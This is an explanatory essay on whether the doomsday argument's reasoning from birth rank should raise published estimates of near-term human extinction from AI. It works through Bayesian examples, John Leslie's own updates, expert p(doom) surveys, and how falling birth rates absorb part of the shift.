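# Should the doomsday argument raise estimates of near-term extinction from AI?

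## The argument and the estimates it would change

The doomsday argument is probabilistic reasoning about how many humans will ever live. It starts from *birth rank*, a person's position in the order of all human births, past and future. Ours is around the hundred billionth. That is very early if hundreds of trillions of humans will eventually be born, but ordinary if humanity dies out soon. According to the argument, we should therefore consider early extinction more likely than we otherwise would.

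The astrophysicist Brandon Carter thought of the argument but never published on it. The philosopher John Leslie made it known in a series of publications from 1989 on. According to *What, Precisely, Is Carter's Doomsday Argument?*, a paper that rebuilds the argument from Carter's other work, Leslie was "working only from rumours about how Carter was running it". Philosophers now call the standard version the Carter–Leslie argument.

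The doomsday argument matters for AI because many researchers now estimate the probability that AI will cause human extinction, and they base their estimates on evidence about AI. These are *hazard-based estimates*, which use evidence about particular dangers but not birth rank. If the argument is sound, all of them leave out evidence that may be very strong.

### From tickets to people

Scientific American's *Can math predict the end of humanity?* introduces the idea with two drums of numbered tickets, one holding 100 and the other a billion. You reach blindfolded into one of them and pull out ticket 14. The chance of drawing that ticket is 1 in 100 from the small drum and 1 in a billion from the large one, so the draw is ten million times more probable from the small drum. Statisticians call that figure the *likelihood ratio*, which is how many times more probable the evidence is on one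 hypothesis than on another.

Odds compare two probabilities, so a 5% chance against a 95% chance gives odds of 1 to 19. Under Bayes' rule, the standard rule for revising probabilities, you multiply the odds you held before seeing the evidence (the prior odds) by the likelihood ratio to get your new odds. If a coin toss decided which drum you got, the prior odds are even, and ticket 14 makes the odds ten million to one in favour of the small drum. If the organiser instead uses the small drum only once in a hundred million games, the same ticket makes the odds of the small drum about 1 to 10, so the large drum is still the better bet.

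Defenders of the argument need a rule that lets them treat a birth rank like a randomly drawn ticket number. The usual one is the *Self-Sampling Assumption* (SSA), which the philosopher Nick Bostrom set out in 2002. It says you should reason as if you were randomly drawn from all the actual observers in a set called your *reference class*. In the simplest version, that class contains every human who ever lives and nobody else. Scientific American mentions other candidates, including Neanderthals, intelligent aliens and the cyborgs our descendants might become. Including any of them changes your rank, the totals or both.

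Andreas Mogensen, a philosopher who works on the long-term future, goes through the calculation in *Doomsday rings twice*. He allows only two hypotheses. On the first, 100 billion humans will ever live, which corresponds to our failing to get through the present dangerous period. On the second, we get through it and the total is 100 trillion. Your birth rank is 60 billion. If you are a random draw from all humans, every rank is equally likely, so the chance of having that particular one is 1 divided by the total:

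- with 100 billion humans, 1 in 100 billion
- with 100 trillion humans, 1 in 100 trillion

Dividing the first chance by the second gives a likelihood ratio of 1,000 in favour of the smaller total. If you were optimistic after looking at the known dangers and gave the smaller total only a 5% probability, your prior odds on it were 1 to 19. Multiplying by 1,000 gives odds of 1,000 to 19, or about 53 to 1. As a probability, that is 1,000/1,019, a little over 98%. Your confidence in a long future should therefore fall from 95% to less than 2%.

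Your exact birth rank does not affect the ratio, as long as it is smaller than both totals. Mogensen uses a rank of 60 billion, but by Scientific American's count you are roughly the 117 billionth human, which makes the 100 billion hypothesis already false. Raising the totals to 200 billion and 200 trillion, the totals used in *What, Precisely, Is Carter's Doomsday Argument?*, fixes the example and keeps the ratio at 1,000.

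Mogensen sets out the calculation in order to reject it, and he objects to treating birth rank as evidence in this way at all. Many other critics prefer a different rule, the *Self-Indication Assumption* (SIA), under which your existence makes hypotheses with more observers more probable, in proportion to the number of observers. To give the intuition behind SIA, Mogensen notes that if we learned that you and I were the only conscious minds that would ever emerge, we would think ourselves very lucky to be here. SIA gives a thousand times the weight to a future with a thousand times as many people, which exactly cancels the shift from birth rank.

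### Why the argument needs a prior

The doomsday argument supplied only the factor of 1,000 used to calculate the 98% chance of doom. The 5% came from what Mogensen describes as the available evidence about the extinction risks we face, with anthropic reasoning (reasoning from one's own existence or position) set aside. The calculation needs a hazard-based estimate like this as its starting point.

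Applying the same rule to other priors shows how much this matters. The middle column below is for a long future with only ten times as many people as the short one, and the right-hand column is for Mogensen's figure of a thousand times as many.

| Prior probability of the smaller total | After a likelihood ratio of 10 | After a likelihood ratio of 1,000 |
|---|---|---|
| 0.01% | 0.1% | 9.1% |
| 1% | 9.2% | 91.0% |
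| 5% | 34.5% | 98.1% |
| 10% | 52.6% | 99.1% |
| 50% | 90.9% | 99.9% |

Two people can accept the argument in full, agree on the ratio of 1,000, and still end up at 9% and 99%.

The reasoning behind a prior can matter too. *What, Precisely, Is Carter's Doomsday Argument?* starts with a person who thinks early extinction ("Quick Doom", 200 billion people) and late extinction ("Later Doom", 200 trillion) are equally likely. The simple calculation raises this person's probability of Quick Doom from 50% to 1,000/1,001, or 99.9%. But they could have started at 50% either because they are sure that exactly half of all species like ours die early, or because they have no idea what the fraction is and 50% is the average of their guesses.

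The paper therefore applies the update to theories about that fraction, which it labels *x*. If *x* is 0, every such species has a long run, and only one observer in a thousand has an early birth rank like ours. If *x* is 1, all of them do. The share is 1/(1,000 − 999*x*), and our early rank favours each theory in proportion to that share. If every value of *x* is equally plausible at the start, the probability of Quick Doom rises from 50% to about 86%. If the prior is concentrated around one half, the probability rises only to 66%. Two priors with more of their weight near 0 and 1 give 95% and 97%, and the paper suggests that Carter would have preferred a prior of this kind. A person who was certain that *x* is exactly one half would not update. So even on a reading friendly to Carter, two people who start with the same probability of Quick Doom may need to update by very different amounts.

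One relative of the argument seems to produce a forecast from birth rank alone. The astrophysicist J. Richard Gott III reasons that there is a 50% chance that we fall in the middle half of all humans. With 117 billion births so far and 132 million more each year, Scientific American calculates a 50% chance that the last human birth will come between 295 and 2,659 years from now. Gott's method has had some success. In 1969 he visited the Berlin Wall, then eight years old, and gave it a 50% chance of lasting another 2.67 to 24 years. It came down in 1989, within that range. But Scientific American applies the reasoning only when we have no evidence to the contrary, and Gott used only the Wall's age. For a person who already has a considered view on AI, the Carter–Leslie version is the relevant one, because it uses that view as a prior probability.

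### What people mean by p(doom)

Hazard-based estimates for AI are usually called *p(doom)*, a half-joking abbreviation of "probability of doom". *The three main doctrines on the future of AI* (2025) quotes Wikipedia's definition, the probability of "existentially catastrophic outcomes" from AI. But as *The AI Risk Spectrum* (2025) points out, some people mean human extinction, some mean any existential catastrophe, and some include permanent disempowerment, in which humans survive but lose control of their future. Many estimates also have no time frame.

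The estimate that drew most attention in 2026 came from Evan Hubinger, who leads the Alignment Science team at the AI company Anthropic. In September he put the odds of human extinction within the next decade at over 10%, as Axios' *AI's extinction debate breaks containment* reported. He was giving a personal view in support of Jacob Coxon, a colleague who had just resigned and accused the leading AI companies of "gambling with our lives". Hubinger's estimate concerns future systems, and Common Dreams reported his statement that the risk from present models is low. The same month Neel Nanda, a research scientist at Google DeepMind, gave at least a 10% chance that AI could lead to human extinction and called that "ridiculously high", according to The Jerusalem Post's *AI researchers warn companies rushing self-improving systems despite safety risk*.

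Other well-known estimates are harder to compare. Axios reports that Geoffrey Hinton, the Nobel-winning AI pioneer, puts the chance of extinction at 10% to 20%, but *The three main doctrines on the future of AI* lists his estimate as 50%. Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, told Axios in 2025 that there was a 25% chance of things going "really, really badly", which could include many outcomes besides extinction. *The AI Risk Spectrum* lists estimates ranging from less than 0.01%, by the computer scientist Yann LeCun, to 99.9%, by the computer scientist Roman Yampolskiy.

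The most recent large survey of AI researchers with published extinction figures appears to be the 2023 round of the Expert Survey on Progress in AI, which had 2,778 respondents. *Views on AI Existential Risk Before and After a Public Event* (2026) reproduces one of its questions, on the probability that future AI advances will cause human extinction or a similarly permanent and severe disempowerment. Among the 1,321 researchers who answered, the median was 5% and the mean 16.2%, so a minority with very high estimates must have raised the mean. The question had no time limit. For risk within 100 years, *The AI Risk Spectrum* gives a mean of 14.4% from the same survey. The organisers ran another round in 2024, but AI Impacts' *FAQ* on the survey's methods still described the results as "coming soon" in October 2025.

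Sandle (2026), in *AI researchers sound alarm over self-improving systems and catastrophic risk*, reported in November on a newer survey in which more than half of the AI researchers questioned favoured slowing or stopping the development of the most capable AI systems. That is an opinion about policy and can't be converted into a probability. Answers also depend heavily on who is asked. When organisers put a version of the 2023 question to people who had chosen to attend a public event on AI risk at Harvard, the average answer was 50.5%.

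The best recent estimates from a standing panel are in the Forecasting Research Institute's *Forecasting Major Risks from AI*, which reports a survey of AI experts, practised forecasters and members of the public in May and June 2026. Respondents estimated the chance of an AI-caused catastrophe that kills more than 10% of the people alive within a five-year period. If AI progress up to 2030 is slow, the median expert put the chance at 0.08% by 2030, 1% by 2050 and 2% by 2100. If progress is rapid, the figures were 1%, 5% and 10%. With rapid progress, the median for a catastrophe of that size from any cause by 2100 was 15%.

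None of these numbers can go straight into Mogensen's calculation, because the doomsday argument is about how many people are ever born. A disaster that kills a tenth of humanity could leave more than seven billion people alive, with all their descendants still to come. Humans who have permanently lost control to AI might also go on having children for a million years, in which case our birth rank would be evidence against that outcome, just as it is against happier long futures.

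Birth rank also hardly favours one extinction date this century over another. At 132 million births a year, extinction ten years from now would come after about 1.3 billion more births, and extinction in 2100 after about ten billion more. Added to the 117 billion births so far, these give nearly the same total. Hubinger's 10% is therefore only part of the prior that the argument needs. The remaining 90% includes futures in which people die out in 2045 or 2090, from AI or from something else, and these also count as futures with a small total number of births.

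### Raise the number or leave it alone?

Someone who accepts the argument will regard a p(doom) of 10% as incomplete, because it accounts for what we know about AI but not for birth rank, which is also evidence. This holds even if the 10% rests on careful research, since Bayes' rule applies to well-informed priors as much as to guesses. Leslie used the argument this way, looking at the dangers first and updating afterwards. If the ratio is anything like 1,000, the update is much larger than most of the differences between experts' estimates.

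The opposing view is that birth rank adds nothing once we have specific evidence about a danger. In a popular form of this view, listed by Scientific American, an asteroid or a nuclear war can end the world, but a birth rank has no causal connection to any real danger and so cannot be evidence of one. This form is weak, because ticket 14 was excellent evidence that your hand was in the small drum even though it did not cause your hand to be there. But if you take off the blindfold after the draw and read the number of tickets printed on the side of the drum, the ticket adds no further information about which drum it is. If our evidence about AI is like that printed number, the doomsday argument should not change p(doom).

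Estimates of the risk from AI range from below 0.01% to 99.9%, so nobody seems to have evidence as good as that. Defenders of the second view therefore need weaker evidence to be enough, such as a well-founded judgement of how likely an AI catastrophe is, without knowledge of whether it will happen. The reconstruction of Carter's reasoning partly supports them, because it implies that a person who is certain of the true chance of early extinction should not change their estimate. But hardly anyone who offers a p(doom) would claim to be certain of that chance.

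## Leslie's procedure: survey the dangers, then update

John Leslie applied the doomsday argument to his own estimate of the risk of human extinction. In *The End of the World* (1996), he describes the dangers in two chapters and judges their likelihood in a third, then turns to the doomsday argument in the fifth and sixth. He gave his numbers in a short article, *The end is nigh* (1996), published a month before the book. He had at first been inclined to put the risk of extinction within five centuries at about 5%, but changed this to 40% when he considered the same dangers in light of the doomsday argument.

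### The dangers behind the 5%

Leslie called the 5% a "guesstimate" but gave reasons for it. He began with war. The Soviet Union had collapsed but the bombs remained, accidental war might be more likely than ever, and nuclear weapons were spreading even to poor countries. An aggressor could also use gene splicing to make new diseases and release them as an aerosol, and the vaccine meant to protect the aggressor's own side might fail. He also worried about natural disease, because crowded cities breed new strains and travellers spread them worldwide. When myxomatosis first reached Australia, it killed 99.8% of infected rabbits.

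The environmental dangers included runaway warming and the loss of the ozone layer, which could kill the ocean plankton on which much other life depends. Warmer land and seabeds would release methane, a much stronger greenhouse gas than carbon dioxide, and so cause further warming. Leslie also included stranger possibilities. A particle accelerator might create a lump of quark matter that converts everything it touches, or disturb empty space and start a bubble of destruction that expands at nearly the speed of light. An engineered organism or tiny self-copying machines might choke out all other life.

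In Times Higher Education's *Apocalypse sooner or later* (1996), the electrical engineer Ronald Bracewell listed 23 headings from Leslie's book, including unwillingness to rear children, annihilation by extraterrestrials and "something-we-know-not-what", which appears twice. A further group covers risks from philosophy, such as the view that nobody has a duty to keep the human race going.

Computers appear in both lists. Leslie thought self-copying machines were probably two or three centuries away and saw ordinary computers as the nearer threat. In the article he pointed out that computers already controlled nuclear weapons, to a degree that governments kept secret, and ran information systems whose breakdown could be catastrophic. He also wrote that people working on artificial intelligence often expected computers to overtake humans during the coming century. Several of them thought it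 might be good if computers then replaced all of us, since computers could be smarter, happier and longer-lived. At least one expert had announced that he was working towards this, and Leslie added that the computers "might soon be working towards it themselves".

Leslie didn't share the enthusiasm. He thought it far from clear that computers, however smart, would ever be conscious and so have lives worth living.

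Replacement by machines is an awkward case for the doomsday argument, because the total number of humans stays small only if the machines don't count as human. Leslie's answer in the book, quoted by Bostrom (2002) in *The Doomsday Argument*, is that the next few centuries offer little chance of transferring human thought to machines in a way that would lead people to call them human. Bostrom objects that many people who had thought seriously about the matter expected machines with human-level thought before 2050. Leslie also held that we may include much-modified descendants or leave them out, depending on whose survival we are asking about. Someone who fears that AI will replace us is presumably asking about the survival of humans like ourselves, and so may leave the machines out on Leslie's view.

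Some of the worries did not come true. Quentin Smith, a philosopher, wrote a critical notice of Leslie's book, *John Leslie, The End Of The World* (Smith 1998). He reports that Leslie answered one of Smith's criticisms by citing press forecasts that the millennium bug might crash 45,000 mainframe computers, paralyse whole societies and send some weapon systems out of control. Nothing of the kind happened in 2000. But the 5% was a guess at the total risk from all dangers, and Leslie gave no separate figure in his article for computers or anything else, so nobody can calculate how much to subtract for a worry that failed.

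The 5% estimate is low by present standards. Spread evenly over five centuries, it comes to about 1% per century from all causes combined. Evan Hubinger's 2026 estimate was over 10% within a decade.

### A factor of about 13

Leslie didn't give a likelihood ratio in the article, but his two percentages imply one. A risk of 5% means odds of 5 to 95, and a risk of 40% means odds of 40 to 60. Dividing the second by the first gives

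(40/60) ÷ (5/95) ≈ 12.7.

So Leslie updated as though our birth rank were about 13 times more probable if humanity dies out within five centuries than if it survives longer.

That is far below what his own description of the argument would support. He wrote in the article that, because of the population explosion, roughly one in ten of all the humans born so far are alive now, and that share would stay the same if humanity ended soon. If humanity lasted much longer, perhaps only one human in 10,000 would have lived when we did, and if it colonised the galaxy, perhaps fewer than one in ten million. Comparing one in ten with one in 10,000 gives a likelihood ratio of 1,000, and the galactic case gives at least a million.

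A ratio of 1,000 takes 5% to about 98%, as in Mogensen's example and a similar one of Bostrom's, yet Leslie stopped at 40%.

### The discount for an undetermined future

Smith reports in a footnote that Leslie privately gave him 5% as his estimate before the doomsday argument and 30%, the figure in the book, as his estimate after it. Leslie said the estimate went no higher because the universe may well be indeterministic to a significant extent.

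In the Scientific American example, the drum's contents were already fixed when you drew your ticket. Suppose instead that the drum holds 100 tickets when you draw, and somebody will toss a coin afterwards to decide whether to bring the total up to a billion. You draw ticket 14. You would have drawn a low number however the coin landed, so the ticket is no evidence about the toss. Birth rank may likewise be poor evidence about the length of human history if that length still depends on events that are not yet determined. Bostrom doesn't accept that indeterminism weakens the argument, and philosophers disagree more generally about whether known chances block the update.

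Leslie didn't say how he got from "a significant extent" to a number. We can crudely estimate his discount by supposing that the argument either applies in full, which raises the estimate from 5% to 98%, or fails completely, which leaves it at 5%. A final estimate of 40% then implies that he gave the argument about a 38% chance of applying, and 30% implies about 27%. On this reading Leslie, the argument's best-known defender, thought it more likely than not that birth rank should change nothing. But he may well have thought of the discount as a matter of degree, in which case these percentages measure only how much of the update he kept.

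The explanation fits the rest of what Leslie wrote, but he never mentions indeterminism in the article that contains the 40%, so someone who read only that article wouldn't know why the figure isn't 98%. He was open about the discount later. In the abstract of *Risking human extinction* (1999), he writes of accepting the argument in "a weakened form" because the world is probably indeterministic. In *Infinitely long afterlives and the doomsday argument* (2008), he went further, suggesting that in a non-deterministic world the argument may not support a strongly pessimistic conclusion at all.

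The factor could also be modest without any discount if the long future isn't very long. *Doomsday rings twice* notes that Leslie regarded the next century and a half as the dangerous period. If humanity went extinct a hundred years from now, at today's 132 million births a year, about 130 billion humans would have lived in total. A total 12.7 times as large is about 1.65 trillion, which humanity would reach in roughly 11,600 years at the same birth rate. So a person who expected survivors of the present dangers to stay on Earth for about that long and then die out could go from 5% to 40% by the ordinary calculation.

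Nothing in the article suggests that Leslie reasoned this way, and the long futures he described there are much bigger. Indeterminism is the better explanation. Leslie himself gave it as the reason for the 30%, but we can only infer that it also explains the 40%.

### The figures in the book

People who cite Leslie usually give his estimate as a 30% risk of extinction over five centuries. Bracewell quotes the sentence it comes from, in which Leslie says the probability of avoiding extinction for that long is "encouragingly high, perhaps as high as 70 per cent". That makes 30% his minimum estimate of the risk. The 40% in the article is consistent with this, so he need not have changed his mind between February and March.

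Aird (2020), a database of published estimates of existential risk, correctly lists Leslie's figure as "at or above 30%" but omits that it already includes the doomsday argument. The 5% is the right figure for anyone who wants Leslie's hazard-based estimate.

Leslie also taught the method with examples that produce much larger updates. In one, described by Reilly (1998) in *The Long View*, you think it 98% likely that 1,000 people have entered a lottery and 2% likely that only ten have. Your name is then among the first three drawn. The chance of that is 3 in 10 in the small lottery and 3 in 1,000 in the large one, a ratio of 100, so the probability of the small lottery rises from 2% to 67%. According to Reilly, Leslie held that risks to humanity which we might dismiss at 1% or 2% would grow similarly. A ratio of 100 raises a 1% risk to just over 50%.

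| Case | Before | After | Implied likelihood ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| Leslie's book, as he explained it to Smith | 5% | 30% | 8.1 |
| Leslie's article | 5% | 40% | 12.7 |
| Lottery example, as Reilly reports it | 2% | 67% | 100 |
| Bostrom's worked example | 5% | 98% | 1,000 |

The first two rows are Leslie's judgements about humanity. The last two illustrate how the rule works and don't include a discount, so neither is Leslie's forecast.

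Suppose you put the total risk of early extinction, from AI and everything else, at 10%. Bostrom's ratio of 1,000 raises it to 99%, while Leslie's factors raise it to between 47% and 59%, which is still alarming but leaves survival about as likely as not.

A smaller factor also makes the survey of dangers more important. With a factor of 1,000, priors of 1% and 5% both rise above 90%, so the choice between them hardly affects the result. With Leslie's factor of 12.7, they rise to 11% and 40%.

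### Later restatements

Leslie kept returning to the argument, and his conclusions became vaguer. In 1999 he wrote that if humanity survived for many more centuries, and perhaps colonised the galaxy, we could easily be among the earliest 0.001% of all humans. The final total would then be about 100,000 times the number born so far. A full update using that ratio, starting from a prior of 5%, would leave almost no chance of survival. Yet he concluded that humans may well have a good chance of surviving the next five centuries. His list of threats still included computers replacing humans entirely, "as some people think would be desirable".

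Leslie (2010), in *The risk that humans will soon be extinct*, again supposed that only one human in a hundred thousand would have lived as early as we do if the species spread across the galaxy. By then he conceded that there was controversy over how to apply the principle behind the argument. He considered it safe to conclude that the chances of galactic colonisation "cannot be high", and the abstract gives no percentage.

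This is a different claim from the one he made in 1996. The 2010 conclusion would hold if humanity never colonised the galaxy but lived on Earth for a hundred thousand years, with no catastrophe in this century or the next five. It is much less useful than the move from 5% to 40% for deciding whether to raise an estimate of near-term extinction.

### What reviewers objected to

Several reviewers liked one part of the book but saw little value in the other. John Allemang, in Quill and Quire's *The End of the World*, found Leslie most accessible on the dangers and thought he gave "disproportionate" space to the abstract theory. Allemang understood that the theory was meant to make readers take the dangers more seriously, but he doubted they needed it, since a nervous public was already quick to fear runaway science. The philosopher Torbjörn Tännsjö, in *Doom soon?* (1997), sympathised with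 the book's main thrust but found the doomsday argument unconvincing. By contrast, the philosopher Antony Flew, as Smith quotes him, found the argument "manifestly valid" and would say no more about it.

Reilly called the book "a bit of a mess". He complained that Leslie listed the dangers with little attention to order or plausibility, and used far too many examples about urns and lotteries. Still, Reilly judged the book a valuable exercise. He understood better than most that Leslie wanted to show how much more worried we should be about dangers that look remote when we take a long future for granted.

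Bracewell made the most specific complaint. Leslie discussed each danger in detail and explained Bayesian analysis at length, but then, according to Bracewell, told readers merely what he felt inclined to say. An actuary who knows how several causes of death are distributed over time can combine them into a yearly probability of dying and a life expectancy. Bracewell thought Leslie should have done the same for humanity. Leslie's stated reason for declining was that a total risk cannot exceed 100%, which did not impress Bracewell.

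Leslie could fairly have defended the 5% as an informal estimate. Actuaries work from records of deaths, and no such records exist for vacuum collapse or replacement by computers, so formally combining those risks would have made a set of guesses look precise. But this defense doesn't cover the second step, from 5% to 30% or 40%. To follow that step, readers needed the likelihood ratio and the size of the discount for indeterminism. Leslie gave neither in the article, and Bracewell's complaint suggests that he didn't derive the book's figure step by step either. The two halves of his procedure do belong together, since the survey provides the prior that the argument needs.

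Mark Greenberg's 1999 review in the London Review of Books went further and questioned whether the survey mattered to the argument. Greenberg wrote that the argument requires us to raise our best estimate of the risk, however good that estimate is. On Greenberg's account, the argument relies on nothing peculiar to our present situation, and people at any other point in history would have had to make the same revision. Greenberg also argued that we cannot treat ourselves as a random sample of humanity. This is an objection to using birth rank as evidence, and it would apply even if Leslie had listed no dangers.

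At least one reader thought Leslie had already dealt with the first point. In *Doomsday Argument* (1997), a mailing-list message, the writer Damien Broderick took Leslie to be saying that the argument works only if there are objective reasons to expect doom, such as nuclear weapons. Broderick admitted that the reasoning escaped him at that moment, but he saw that it meant people can change the odds by changing the dangers. Bostrom describes Leslie's attitude similarly, as a call for greater caution rather than a reason for despair.

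According to Reilly, Leslie answered the point about other times in history by saying that a Roman who reasoned this way would have been right to find his own position unlikely, and that the population explosion has since changed the odds. The survey of dangers gives Leslie a simpler answer. Suppose a well-informed Roman, with no bombs or engineered germs to consider, had put the risk of extinction within five centuries at one in ten thousand. Multiplying the odds by Leslie's 12.7 would have raised the risk to about one in 790, still low enough for him to keep planning for his great-grandchildren.

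## Working out how much of the update falls on AI

Even if the doomsday argument is valid and needs no discount, it isn't enough to work out how far to raise an estimate of extinction from AI, because the calculations so far have compared only two futures, a short one and a long one. War, disease or a birth rate that never recovers could also produce a short future, so only part of the update applies to AI.

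The doomsday argument still shifts probability towards there being fewer humans in total when we consider many possible futures. Critics Kevin Korb and Jonathan Oliver claimed that we can make this shift as small as we like by considering enough possible totals. In *Invalid Objections Against the Doomsday Argument*, Bostrom replied using their own example, which gives equal weight to 2,048 possible totals and makes you the 60 billionth human. The update still cuts the expected number of humans by over 43%. How the shift divides among the futures depends on their prior probabilities.

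### Four futures

To extend the rule from two futures to several, you divide each future's prior probability by its total number of births, then rescale the results so they add up to 100%.

Here is an illustrative example. Only the 10% for AI resembles a published estimate, Evan Hubinger's figure of over 10% within a decade.

| Future | Prior | Total births | Prior (in %) ÷ births (in billions) | After the update |
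|---|---|---|---|---|
| AI causes extinction within a decade | 10% | 120 billion | 0.0833 | 67% |
| Another catastrophe causes extinction within a century | 3% | 130 billion | 0.0231 | 19% |
| Population declines slowly, with no catastrophe | 5% | 300 billion | 0.0167 | 13% |
| Humanity has a long future | 82% | 100 trillion | 0.0008 | 0.7% |

The numbers in the fourth column add up to 0.1239, and AI's 0.0833 is 67% of that.

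The birth totals for the first two futures are fairly close to demographic estimates. The Population Reference Bureau's *How Many People Have Ever Lived on Earth?* estimates 117.0 billion births by 2022 and projects 118.8 billion by 2035 and 120.8 billion by 2050. Extinction within a decade would therefore mean a total of about 119 billion, slightly below the 120 billion in the table. The 130 billion for the second future is about right for a catastrophe at the end of the next hundred years but too high for an earlier one. Changing the two totals to 119 billion and 124 billion moves every result by less than one percentage point.

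The number of past births is much less certain. Random Lives' *How many people have ever lived?* (2026) estimates only 66 billion, with a range of 55 to 82 billion. Most of the disagreement with PRB's estimate of 117 billion comes from PRB's assumption that life expectancy was 10 to 12 years for most of history, which implies extremely high birth rates. Random Lives found no documented population in which life expectancy stayed that low for long. However, Scientific American's *How Many People Have Ever Lived on Earth?* argues that 117 billion is far too small.

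The result for AI isn't very sensitive to this. If 66 billion people have been born so far, and future births stay as they are in the example, AI ends up at 71% instead of 67%. If the number is 200 billion, AI ends up at 64%.

### AI competes with other short futures

If the calculation included only the AI future and the long future, a 10% prior for AI extinction would rise to about 99%. Adding two other short futures, with a combined prior of just 8%, lowers the result to 67%. The odds of AI extinction still rise by a factor of about 18, somewhat more than the 12.7 implied by Leslie's article, although this calculation includes no discount for indeterminism.

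Birth rank provides almost no evidence for AI over the other catastrophes. In the example, the update moves AI extinction from 3.3 to 3.6 times as likely as another catastrophe. The ratio changes only because the AI catastrophe is placed earlier, when fewer people have been born. A person who thought engineered disease was the bigger danger would still think so after the update.

So AI gains roughly in proportion to its prior share of the short futures, and people who disagree about AI before the update will still disagree after it. Suppose someone gives AI extinction a prior of 1%, moves the other nine percentage points to the long future and changes nothing else. The update raises AI extinction to 17% and the other catastrophes to 47%. Someone who starts with AI at 0.01% ends up at about 0.2%. With only two futures and a likelihood ratio of 1,000, 0.01% would have become 9%.

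The size of the long future mattered a great deal in the two-future version, but it hardly matters here. In the example, the long future's probability has fallen to 0.7%. Replacing its 100 trillion births with a galactic civilisation a million times larger would remove that 0.7%, but the probability of extinction from AI would rise only from 67% to 68%. Almost all the remaining uncertainty is about which short future we are in, and birth rank provides little evidence about that.

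All four futures need to go into the same calculation, because updating each hazard separately can produce probabilities that add up to more than 100%.

### Extinction in 2035 or in 2125?

The table puts the probability of an AI catastrophe in the next decade at 67% after the update, but the date comes entirely from the prior. If the prior placed the catastrophe at the end of the next hundred years, with 130 billion births instead of 120 billion, its probability after the update would be 65%.

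Few births separate extinction in 2035 from extinction in 2125, relative to all the births before them. Using PRB's total for 2035 and assuming 132 million births a year after that, extinction in 2125 would come after about 131 billion births, compared with 119 billion for 2035. The likelihood ratio in favour of the earlier date is 1.1. Someone who was certain that AI would kill everyone in one of those two years, and thought them equally likely, should move from 50% to 52% for 2035. Even the 225 years since 1800, the busiest period in history for births, account for only one in five of all the people who have ever lived, according to *After the Spike*, Literary Hub's extract from a book by the economists Dean Spears and Michael Geruso.

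Bostrom acknowledges this limit in a footnote, where he says that a conclusion such as doom within 200 years requires extra assumptions about future population and how the risks will change over time. Forecasts that use birth rank without a prior based on hazards tend to leave the date of extinction very uncertain. For example, Scientific American calculates that at 130 million births a year, humanity would take another 17,100 years to reach Gott's 95% upper limit of 2.34 trillion humans.

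In *Apocalypse Now?*, the cosmologist Fergus Simpson (2016) accepts the doomsday argument but gets a fairly mild forecast of a 13% chance of extinction by 2100, or about 0.2% a year. Simpson starts from a broad range of possible population sizes for civilisations, without looking at any particular danger. If *r* people have been born so far, the chance that the final total is less than *N* is then 1 − *r*/*N*. Simpson takes *r* to be around 100 billion, give or take a factor of three, and assumes 140 million births a year.

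That comes to about 2% for a decade, against 67% in the example above. Both calculations lower the probability of large totals in the same way. The results differ because Simpson spreads the prior over a huge range of totals, while the example puts 10% on a single decade because of evidence about AI. A reader who finds 67% hard to believe may therefore want to re-examine the 10% before rejecting the argument.

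One way to estimate dates more precisely, though it requires further assumptions, is to count the time people live through instead of the number of births. This relies on the Strong Self-Sampling Assumption, under which you reason as if your present moment were a random draw from all the moments that observers experience. *Doomsday Argument with Strong Self-Sampling Assumption*, a forum post, estimates that humans have lived through one to two trillion person-years. Seven billion people would live through the same amount again in about 200 years. But even this version, with a population of about 8.5 billion, favours extinction in 2035 over extinction in 2125 by a factor of only 1.4 to 1.7, which would raise a 50% credence in the earlier date to about 60%.

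The other way is to choose a narrower reference class. Turchin, in *A Meta-Doomsday Argument*, considers the class of people who know about the doomsday argument, which he dates from 1993. The class was 25 years old in 2018, when he wrote the paper, so Gott's method gave it a 50% chance of disappearing by 2043. That sounds much more like a forecast about AI, but Turchin concedes that the class could end without a catastrophe if everybody loses interest in the argument.

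Simpson thinks it is a mistake to choose a class based on recent landmarks. Relatively few people have been born since the invention of nuclear weapons, but that will always be true of some recent event. We also can't see the future landmarks that we narrowly missed, such as Simpson's example of the arrival of strong AI. *The Doomsday Argument* takes narrowing the class to an absurd extreme. If you count only people born on or after the day you were born, you are always among the very first, and should always expect extinction soon.

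### Falling birth rates take part of the shift

The total number of humans could stay small without a catastrophe. In *The Doomsday Argument*, Bostrom points out that a shrinking population could reconcile our early birth rank with extremely long survival. He therefore thinks "Doom will probably strike soon" is a poor summary of the conclusion, and that a list of alternatives would be better.

The slow-decline future in the example could last a very long time. A total of 300 billion births allows about 182 billion more. Over a million years, that is 182,000 births a year, enough for a steady population of about 15 million people who live to 80. Turchin likewise calculates that a world of a few million people could put off the predicted end for about a million years. Simpson describes a happier version, in which people live almost indefinitely and so have very few children. That version no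 longer avoids the predicted end if we count moments of experience instead of births, since long-lived people have more of them.

This used to look like a remote possibility, but demographers now take long-term population decline seriously. The United Nations' *WPP2024 Key Messages* (2024) says that world population will probably peak this century, whereas a decade earlier the estimated probability was around 30%. 红星新闻's *新研究：2026年全球生育率或首次跌破更替水平，人口峰值将提前至2056年* (2026), a Chinese news report, says that the economists Jesús Fernández-Villaverde and Patrick Norrick think global fertility may fall below replacement level for the first time in 2026. Their model projects a population peak of 9.0 billion in 2056, compared with the UN's projection of about 10.3 billion in the mid-2080s.

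What happens after the peak matters more for the doomsday argument. On the Hear This Idea podcast episode *Dean Spears on the Case for People*, Spears said that depopulation is now the most likely future. University of Navarra's *La despoblación mundial que viene*, a review of his book with Geruso, reports their estimate that only about 30 billion more people will ever be born if fertility keeps falling as it is now. That would bring the total number of people ever born to 150 billion, half the figure in the example.

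Estimates of how long this would take differ widely. The demographers Swanson and Tayman (2025) calculate that humans could be extinct by 2394 if the current decline in birth rates continues. *Population collapse?*, by the campaign group Population Connection, says that the decline in Spears's projections stretches over 2,000 years. But the two are closer in the number of future births, which is what matters for the doomsday argument. If births fell in a straight line from 132 million a year now to zero in 2394, about 24 billion more people would be born, bringing the total ever born to roughly 142 billion.

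The next table keeps the prior for AI at 10% and for other catastrophes at 3%. The first row repeats the original example. The second uses the lower total for slow decline. The third also raises the prior for slow decline to 50% and lowers the prior for the long future by the same 45 percentage points.

| Slow decline: prior and total births | AI extinction | Other catastrophe | Slow decline | Long future |
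|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5%, 300 billion | 67% | 19% | 13% | 0.7% |
| 5%, 150 billion | 59% | 16% | 24% | 0.6% |
| 50%, 150 billion | 19% | 5% | 76% | 0.1% |

In the last row, the argument again almost rules out a long future, but the estimate for AI less than doubles. Most of the probability goes to a future in which nothing dramatic happens and people have too few children.

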